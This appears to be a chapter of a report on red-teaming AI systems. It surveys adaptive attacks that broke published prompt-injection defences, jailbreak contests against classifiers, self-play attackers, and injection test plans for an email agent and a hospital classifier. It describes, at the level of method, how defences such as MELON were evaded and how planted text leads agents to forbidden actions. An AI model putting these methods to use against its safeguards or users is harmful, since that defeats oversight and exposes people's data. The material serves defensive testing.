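Self-play resembles Mądry and colleagues' min-max training, with the attacker model doing the inner maximisation. For small changes to an image, they had some evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst case. Nobody has comparable evidence for text. If the attacker model misses a class of attacks, the defender can reach a low training loss while remaining vulnerable to it.

OpenAI's best evidence for self-play comes from a controlled experiment with a small defender model. Training it against an attacker that learned alongside it gave better robustness on held-out tests than training against fixed attackers, even ones that could query the defender. But of the six sets of attacks in the direct-injection tests OpenAI describes, five came from its own automated attackers and only one from outside. These tests show that the defender can generalise to new attacks from related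 attackers, but they don't establish that it resists unrelated attackers.

The GPT-6 Astra results described earlier help separate the two. Astra's failure rate was about an eighteenth of its predecessor's on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, but only about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's on Gray Swan's competition attacks. The two tests count success differently, and much else changed between the models. Still, the results are consistent with self-play giving real protection against other people's attacks and considerably more against its own attacker's.

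A model can also be vulnerable to attacks that its training didn't cover. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's report that training Claude to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text pasted by a user. GPT-Red also has gaps, since OpenAI says it has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

OpenAI hopes for a self-reinforcing cycle in which more robust models provide a better learning signal for the next attacker. But more robust models could also make rewards so rare that the attacker learns little. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, so an attacker that did no better would earn a reward about once in 2,000 attempts. Starting each attacker from a stronger model should help. Including older defenders would also provide some rewards, but many would be for attacks the newest model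 already resists.

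## Human red teamers and how their work combines with automated search

People have to specify what an automated attacker looks for. When OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers, people designed the scenarios and chose the harmful goals for both. People also notice failures that nobody listed in advance. Red teamers who tried the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. A program searching for harmful words would have missed this, because the words could be harmless.

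*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed a set of red-teaming exercises and found that each had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. The sample probably makes red teaming look more effective than it is, since companies have little reason to write up an exercise that found nothing. The review also describes red teaming as loosely structured, with results that depend on who is on the team.

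### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Designers of defences for language models usually test a defence by replaying a fixed list of old attacks or by running a general-purpose algorithm such as GCG on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that both tests are far too easy, especially when the designers used similar attacks to build the defence.

Running a standard algorithm made sense for image classifiers, because PGD finds adversarial examples much better than any person could. In ordinary computer security, people devise most of the best attacks and use programs to help, except for simple searches such as password guessing. Nasr and colleagues think attacks on language models are closer to ordinary security. They attacked 12 published defences, using against each the methods they expected to work best, chosen from gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search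 and human attackers.

The evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes some of the earlier attempts and the target's responses as input and writes eight new versions. The software runs them on the target, and another model scores each from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no score wouldn't measure progress. The pool stores the best candidates of different lengths and kinds to keep some variety. The search stops after 800 queries if it hasn't succeeded.

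These are the success rates of the automated attacks. The filters were protecting an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Kind of defence | Idea behind it | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mark which text to trust, repeat the user's request, or add a tuned warning | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 95% or more; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Teach the model to resist attacks prepared beforehand | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
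| Filtering | Block text that a separate classifier flags | PromptGuard, 94%; Protect AI and Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret checks | Run a hidden test that an injection should disturb | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, every case |

The benchmarks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Fixed attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. In Scale AI's study, Circuit Breakers had also held up well against automated attacks, but not against human red teamers. That gap arose at least partly because nobody had adapted the automated attacks to the defence.

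MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent twice on the same documents, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the documents, and MELON flags an injection. Automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the second run, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first. When the attacker model was given a description of how MELON worked, it searched for such texts directly and the success rate rose to 95%.

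The results varied somewhat between models. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may therefore help a model that is already fairly resistant, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The evidence for this benefit is weak, because the search's results vary a lot from run to run. Some filters also made agents much worse at ordinary tasks. The Gemini agent completed 74% of its tasks with no defence and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

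Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Their results therefore count against defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore an attack, but not against defences that restrict what a deceived agent can do.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should spend time trying to break it by hand, then make it easy for others to try.

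### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues collected human attacks through an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an insertion point, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know which defences, if any, were in place. Shorter attacks scored higher, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked.

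People and the automated search both attempted the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), while at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario while the search ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

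More runs would probably have helped the search. If it had a 20% chance of success per run in each of the nine cases where it failed, ten independent runs would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of solving each case, and would be expected to solve about eight of the nine. The 20% is hypothetical, but a single failed run can't show whether the search would never solve a case or would solve it on the next attempt.

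The 100% figure also slightly overstates the attackers' success, because it includes attacks that reached the attacker's goal but stopped the agent from finishing the user's task. A real victim would be more likely to notice those attacks. The contest required an attack to reach its goal and still let the agent finish the task. By that standard, the share of submissions that succeeded rounds to 0.0% for three pairings of model and defence.

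GPT-Red has since beaten people on the Arena's scenarios, but the comparison favoured the program. A fair test would give a small team and a program the same scenarios, information, time and number of queries. Neither study did this, so they don't show which is better at finding attacks in a prewritten scenario.

### Anthropic's public test

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of a defence that uses classifiers to screen both the user's messages and the model's replies. A developer lists the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden, has a model generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

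In the first test, 183 people spent at least an estimated 3,000 hours over two months on a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power, so Anthropic built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons.

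This time 339 people took part, for a total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, so a test of that length would have ended with no successes. Four participants answered all eight on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four, one of which was a team of two, a total of $55,000.

These figures are not enough to conclude that the prototype was stronger. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The two tests also used different questions and rules.

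The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the defence. But a real attacker could continue for longer than a week.

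In automated tests with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Such measurements are useful for comparing versions of a defence, but they don't show whether a determined person could find one strategy that works on every question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on a successor, in which no attack obtained fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Even if every hour counted as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 3 in 1,700, or one success per 570 hours. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the successor is harder to break than the earlier version, which was broken once in 3,700 hours. It also doesn't rule out that an automated attack could succeed where people failed, such as the UK AI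 Security Institute's attack on production classifiers.

### Gray Swan's relaunched contest

Public contests attract people a company would be unlikely to hire. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan reports that its first competition, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Participants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day.

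In October 2026 Gray Swan redesigned the Arena for agents and opened an indirect prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, which added new scenarios each week until 2 November. The agents ran in simulated environments that Gray Swan and outside testers had first tried to break out of. The company also watched for agents that escaped during the contest. Its rules required a person to supervise each agent under test and barred anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

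Kahn reports that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. An attack on an agent may involve planting a web page or image for it to find, which takes more technical skill than persuading a chatbot. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the community of about 15,000 would have shrunk without a lot of effort to keep it active. The new site therefore offers beginners' exercises and training certificates, and invites strong performers to do paid work for clients.

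A falling success rate in public contests becomes harder to interpret if the pool of skilled attackers shrinks while models improve. Organisers could check for this by including the same older model in each contest. If participants do worse against that model than earlier participants did, part of the fall comes from weaker attacks.

Contest rules also affect success rates. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against one Gemini model without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard protected it. PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers. The rules gave people who had found a working attack a reason to submit shorter versions of it, so the rate partly reflects how many such versions they sent.

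### What the instructions tell testers to find

The organisers also influence the results when they write the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some listed categories of harm in detail, while others never explained what counted as harmful.

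To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison. An attacker model followed each of the 45 versions, using PAIR to refine its prompts, and attacked five open models. Of 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results:

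| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The main findings held when a stronger commercial model wrote the attacks. But the 20,812 attacks amount to fewer independent observations, because they all came from 45 texts, which were derived from five originals. Each original either had examples or didn't, so the apparent effect of examples could be due to something else about those originals. The evidence on detail is better because the researchers varied it deliberately, but its effect differed by subject. The most detailed instructions did better than moderately detailed ones only for psychological harm.

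Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifts them by 1.31. The effect of the target model might have been larger with more varied targets, since all five came from two model families.

No people took part as attackers, so the percentages may not carry over to human teams. A definition of harm might make an attacker model cautious but help a person who is unsure what to look for. With human teams too, if the instructions never mention a kind of harm, finding no examples of it is probably weak evidence that the model is safe in that respect. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the results, or at least describing them where the full text could help an attacker.

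### Who does the testing

A team can also miss a harm because none of its members would recognise it. *STAR* (2024) points out that most red teamers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that most red teaming was done in English. It also recommends treating disagreement among raters as information. If one rater in ten belongs to the group that a reply insults, and only that rater recognises the insult, a majority vote will record the reply as harmless.

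In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people in South Korea who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants drew on their experiences of discrimination to plan attacks meant to make language models repeat that prejudice. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it doesn't show how much more insiders find. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. That finding supports including group members as judges, whether or not they write better attacks.

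A varied team can still produce repetitive attacks. In *Going PLACES* (2026), students in the Global South looked for regional harms in image generators. Many of their prompts contained "blood" or a stand-in such as "red paint", a familiar way to get violent pictures. The organisers sent monthly feedback that discouraged repetition and gave examples of region-specific harms. People can evidently start repeating one trick, much as trained attackers do, but they can change their approach when someone explains the problem.

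### What the work does to testers

Content moderators mostly look at harmful material, while red teamers often have to imagine wanting it and try to produce it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that acting out this role carries its own risks. Red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress despite knowing it wasn't real.

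These reports don't establish how common such problems are among red teamers. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a clinical study of content moderators, suggests that moderation puts some of them at greater risk and that red teaming could do the same. But nobody had assessed the moderators before they started, so the study can't show that the work caused their symptoms. Experiences also vary. Participants in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) generally enjoyed the task, and Kim and colleagues' participants reported both stress and a sense of empowerment.

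In interviews for *AURA* (2024), the better red teamers were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. One interviewee found it reassuring to use prompts from a prepared list because they hadn't come up with the prompts themselves. Automating the attacks could offer the same relief, but somebody still has to read the results. Feffer and colleagues automated all their attacks, and the researchers who reviewed the answers read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

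*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists protective measures, including warnings, breaks and letting people choose topics they can tolerate. Red teamers in the 2022 study were also paid for their time instead of being given quotas, to avoid adding pressure. In prize contests, by contrast, most participants earn nothing however long they spend. That may be acceptable for harmless simulated tasks, but it is a poor way to pay people for exploring violence or abuse.

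### A combined working cycle

Suppose a clinic wants to test an assistant that reads patients' emails and books appointments. People and automated search could divide the work like this:

1. People set the goals and limits. Doctors, receptionists and patients know which mistakes would matter, such as cancelling an urgent scan or telling a relative about a pregnancy. A program left to choose its own goals may favour failures that are easy to score. People may list only the dangers they already know, so a model can suggest others for them to consider. They also decide what the attacker may edit, and restrict the test to a copy of the system with invented patients.

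2. People find the first working attacks. They watch how the assistant handles odd emails and guess which assumptions its builders made. An automated attacker that starts with nothing may fail on every attempt and learn little. But a team that works only by hand may find a few examples and have no idea whether they are isolated accidents.

3. Automated search varies and scales those examples. It can change the wording, language and insertion point, and repeat each version often enough to estimate its success rate. OpenAI says that human exercises alone can't supply the volume and variety of attacks that training needs. A program working alone may return thousands of versions of one trick, so people should review the range of techniques and supply new starting points.

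4. People check and sort the results. An automated judge can do the first pass, but it makes mistakes, so experts should check a sample of its verdicts. They can then group the successes by cause and rank them by harm. Four thousand successful emails may all exploit one excessive permission, while a single email exposes something worse. Asking people to read all 4,000 would be slow and would expose them to more harmful material than necessary.

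5. Developers fix the causes. If the assistant can cancel scans without approval, they can remove that permission instead of blocking particular phrases. Patching each reported email by hand leaves the next variation working. Automated training covers more variations, but may teach the assistant to ignore legitimate requests, so the developers should also rerun ordinary bookings and have the clinic's staff check the results.

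6. People and programs attack again, knowing what the developers changed. Software can quickly replay the old attacks to catch any that still work, but this gives no information about attacks designed for the new version. People can look for ways round the fix, and the search can expand on whatever they find. If neither succeeds, they may just have needed more time. Anthropic's public test also had nothing to report after five days.

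## Which attacks suit which systems

A red team can't try every attack on every system. The attacks worth testing first are those that a plausible attacker could mount and that would do harm if they succeeded.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team chooses attacks. The team starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, considering what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model that can't decode base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, won't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing that attack would waste time. A language model that summarises patients' records can do more damage than the same model helping with short stories.

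By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It describes each failure by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor doesn't have to be hostile. In one operation, testers played users in distress, whom a chatbot could harm.

The table applies the same reasoning to six kinds of system. The ratings are rough priorities for a typical system, and one design choice can change them. For instance, a chatbot that can open web pages also belongs in the agents row.

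| System | Gradient attacks | Black-box queries | Multi-turn escalation | Prompt injection | Poisoning | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or fraud classifier | High for images, where every pixel can change; lower for fraud, where many inputs are fixed | High if outsiders see its answers | None: it holds no conversation | None: it follows no instructions | Medium: a supplier or labeller could plant data | Medium: it may reveal who was in the data, and a copy helps other attacks |
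| Open-weight language model | High: anyone can download the weights | High: cheap, and no provider limits the tries | Medium: it works, but retraining the model to stop refusing may be easier | Low until it reads outside text | High: users can't usually inspect the training data | Medium: the weights are public, but memorised text may be private |
| Closed chatbot | Medium: outsiders need a surrogate, but the developer doesn't | High: any user can retry | High: it looks like normal use | Low, unless it reads files or web pages | Medium: web text and user ratings feed its training | High: users can seek its prompt, memorised text or skills |
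| Assistant with document retrieval | Low: mainly useful for making a planted document rank higher | Medium: an insider can see which documents affect answers | Medium: an insider may coax out restricted details | High: every document it can retrieve is an insertion point | High: a false entry works without any instructions | High: the documents may be confidential |
| Agent with tools | Low if the model is closed | High: attackers can practise on their own account | Medium: it matters if strangers can converse with the agent | High: planted text can lead to actions | Medium: false notes can last for many sessions | High: its tools can reach private data |
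| Model retrained on user or web data | Medium: a surrogate helps in designing poison | Medium: each update may reopen old holes | Medium: planted conversations may become training data | Low from retraining alone | High: outsiders can write to the training data | High: it may memorise users' messages |

The two rows for language models differ less than the difference in access suggests. *SoK* (2025) ran the same 16 black-box attacks on open and closed models without added defences. The attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time on the open models and 26.5% on the closed ones. The rates were almost equal, at 21.2% and 20.4%, when counting only harmful answers to requests that the model had not answered in plain form. Much of the gap therefore probably came from requests that the open models would have answered without an attack. One open model, Ministral-8B, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain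 requests but to only 24.8% on average after an attack had rewritten them. The open and closed models also differed in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights.

Vassilev and colleagues describe three real incidents that support the high rating for poisoning in the last row, all against systems that kept learning after release. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted near-identical samples from a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that family. OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* points out that continuous training brings training data into the running system, so the operator has to protect it there too.

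### The case for simple attacks

One of Microsoft's eight lessons is that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked as well as gradient attacks, and sometimes better. One model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when testers put the request in an image. In another operation, testers found an old flaw in an outdated video-processing component that was separate from the model.

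The account doesn't include success rates for each method, and a team that prefers simple attacks will naturally find that simple attacks work. But there is independent evidence in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then examined web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, and found that the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Face-recognition fraud looks similar. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs.

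The phishing sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would miss a good gradient attack, which would make the detector confidently wrong. Incident reports also may not reveal how an attacker produced an input. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

An attacker will usually choose the cheapest method that works, and the number of queries measures only part of the cost. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If an expert's time costs more than queries, the third-placed team's attack may have been cheaper.

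Gradients are also hard to use in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders normally can't see inside or query models that detect network intrusions. Measurements of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one as freely as a pixel in an image.

### The case for testing with gradients anyway

Sometimes a gradient attack takes the least effort. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied the model that Gmail's malware filter used to identify each file's type and send it to a specialised scanner. Google had published the weights Gmail was using. With Google's permission, the researchers adapted GCG to files and fooled the model in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. A malicious file could then go to a scanner designed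 for a different type.

The 90% measures how often the file-type model failed, not how often malware got through. The researchers evaded the whole filter only in a proof of concept. Still, the attack did not have to fool the specialised scanner, which would have been harder. The researchers also helped Google build and deploy a stronger version of the model. Against it, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

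A developer who has a model's weights should use them to run gradient attacks, even if outsiders will never have access to them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that many black-box attacks are slow ways of estimating what a gradient gives directly. A developer using gradients may find a failure in an hour that would take an attacker a month of queries, and the attacker may have that much time.

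Developers can also alter the model itself. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested attacks that change a model's weights or internal activations. The success of some of these attacks correlated with that of held-out input attacks. Tampering can therefore indicate weaknesses that a limited set of prompts would miss. It is also a realistic attack on open-weight models, because anyone can retrain a downloaded copy.

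A failure found with gradients is more urgent to fix if an attacker could also find it without them. Suppose a bank uses gradients to find small changes that make its fraud classifier approve a fraudulent payment. Its testers can look for the same failure using only queries. If they find it within 500 queries and a customer could make 1,000, the bank should fix it at once. If a million queries don't find it, the bank can fix more exposed problems first, but should check again if the weights leak or someone publishes a better search method.

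### How attacks combine

Attackers can use one type of attack to get the access they need for another. Vassilev and colleagues note that stealing a model is often a step towards white-box attacks. In 2019 researchers did something close to this with an email filter made by Proofpoint, a security company. The filter left its scores in email headers. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634*, anyone who collected enough scores could train a copy of the classifier, use the copy to find what led to favourable scores, and write emails that scored well. If the copy were a neural network, an attacker could also compute gradients on it.

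Fooling that classifier didn't guarantee that an email would be delivered, since customers commonly used it with a second scoring service, according to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). Vassilev and colleagues classify the case as a demonstration by researchers, not a real-world attack.

An attack on an assistant that searches documents may start by planting a file that ranks highly for a common question. The file contains an injection that leads to a harmful tool call. One of Microsoft's operations similarly combined three steps, using only handwritten prompts. The testers used prompts in a less common language to learn which internal functions an application had. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and running the script sent out private user data.

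Testing only the complete attack chain can miss serious weaknesses. If each of three steps independently works 20% of the time, the whole chain works 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and 100 attempts have a 45% chance of producing no success at all. It is better to also test each step separately, starting as if the earlier ones had worked. Multiplying the separate success rates may give the wrong rate for the whole chain, because wording that gets a document retrieved may make its instructions less effective.

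### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, such as gathering information or getting access to the model, and lists the techniques for each. A team can use it to check a plan for omissions and to describe a chain of attacks in terms other teams will recognise. Microsoft's red team uses ATLAS labels for its techniques where it can.

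MITRE (2023) says the catalogue draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. In one case, an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system caused losses of over $77 million. But *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that academics staged some of the supposedly real-world cases without malice, and that some attacks would not achieve a real attacker's goals.

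According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique in its ATLAS catalogue now has one of three labels. "Feasible" means the technique worked in research, "demonstrated" means it worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker used it in a real incident. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the catalogue moved to monthly updates and expanded its coverage of agents.

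The labels don't measure frequency, since one incident is enough for "realized". A technique's absence also isn't evidence that nobody uses it. Mapping several attacks can still show where to put a defence. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous supervision, and looked for techniques that attackers depended on, because blocking one could stop several attack chains.

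### A hospital's image classifier

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Each image follows this path:

X-ray machine → image archive → vendor's model → reading list → radiologist

The model gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 1, and those above 0.8 go to the top of the reading list. A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. Twice a year, the vendor retrains the model on images and corrected diagnoses from its customers and sends out an update.

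The hospital's most important asset is the order of the list, because a patient with a collapsed lung could be seriously harmed while waiting. The hospital also has to protect patients' records and keep the service running. The vendor's assets include training, validation and test data, the model's parameters, and documentation of how developers built it, all listed in OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls*. An attacker could write to the archive, the corrected diagnoses or the update file.

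Someone who can write to the archive could delete an X-ray or swap two patients' images, which is easier than computing an adversarial example. The hospital should therefore test the archive's ordinary security first. For the model itself, a sensible order is:

1. **Poisoning.** A bad update affects every patient, and the hospital can't inspect the training data. Testers try to install an altered update on a test server. They also ask the vendor to retrain a private copy with false diagnoses from one invented customer. The attack succeeds if the altered file runs, or if the poisoned copy misses clearly more collapsed lungs than a clean one.
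2. **Simple black-box changes.** Testers take X-rays from 300 patients with collapsed lungs and crop, rotate or darken copies of them. A change succeeds if the score falls from above 0.8 to below it while a radiologist can still see the problem. Such changes also happen by accident. If one kind of change fails on all 300, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for similar patients is about 1%.
3. **Gradient attacks.** The hospital doesn't have the weights, so the vendor or an independent tester runs PGD on the same images. The success condition is the same, but the altered image must still work after the archive compresses it and the software resizes it. The testers record how large a change this takes.
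4. **Extraction.** If outsiders can query the model, the vendor tests whether its scores reveal whose X-rays were in the training data. Success means identifying patients clearly better than chance, with few false matches.

The plan leaves out multi-turn escalation and prompt injection because the classifier doesn't converse or follow instructions. If the vendor adds a language model that drafts reports, attackers could hide instructions in text stored with the images. The hospital can't search properly for an unknown backdoor without the weights and training data, but it can limit the damage by setting a maximum wait for every X-ray, whatever its score. The vendor should test whether attackers can steal the model. Theft would mainly harm the vendor, but it would also give attackers a copy on which to develop other attacks.

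### An email and calendar agent

Now suppose a small company builds an agent on a closed model, which it reaches through a paid service that returns only text:

User's request, emails, invitations and saved notes → closed model → tool calls → permission checks → mailbox and calendar

The agent can search mail, send replies, and add, move or delete calendar events. The assets at risk include private messages, the calendar, and the ability to send mail in the user's name. The mailbox also receives password-reset links, so an attacker with access to it could get into other accounts. Anyone who knows the user's address can write to three insertion points: an email's body, an attachment and an invitation's description. The saved notes are a fourth, but an attacker can reach them only through the agent.

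| Priority | Attack | Test | Success condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Plant text at each insertion point while a test user makes ordinary requests | The log shows a forbidden action, such as forwarding a private message |
| 2 | Poisoning of saved notes | Send an email with a false claim, then delete it and start a new session | The agent acts on the claim in the new session |
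| 3 | Black-box search | Have an attacker model revise the injections after each reply | A forbidden action within a fixed number of tries |
| 4 | Extraction through multi-turn escalation | Correspond with the agent as a stranger, if it can reply without approval | A reply discloses something the user hasn't shared |
| 5 | Gradient attacks on a surrogate | Tune injections on an open model and send them to the agent | A forbidden action |

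For an email assistant, prompt injection is the first attack to test because a stranger can attempt it with one email. Black-box search is also realistic because an attacker could buy the same product and practise on their own mailbox. Gradient attacks come last because injections tuned on small open models have transferred poorly to leading closed ones.

Four insertion points and five forbidden actions give the team 20 injection scenarios, or 1,000 attempts at 50 tries each. The team reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The team also gives the agent 200 ordinary requests to check that it still does its job.

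The company can't compute gradients on the closed model, but it can give its testers more power than an attacker has. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. The testers can therefore replace the model with a short program that makes whatever tool calls they choose. If the program can forward mail to an unknown address without the user's approval, so could a successful injection. The test is easy to run, gives the same result every time, and measures the worst an attacker could do after fooling the model.

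The company leaves testing for poisoning of the model's original training data to the provider, because it can't inspect that data. The company's permission checks would still limit some of the harm from a backdoor. It also doesn't test for theft of the model, which belongs to the provider, and spends little time on jailbreaks, since a user who wants forbidden text could attack the provider's own chatbot. Subtle errors in summaries are harder to test for because they don't show up in the logs. People have to compare a sample of summaries with the original emails, and they will miss some errors.
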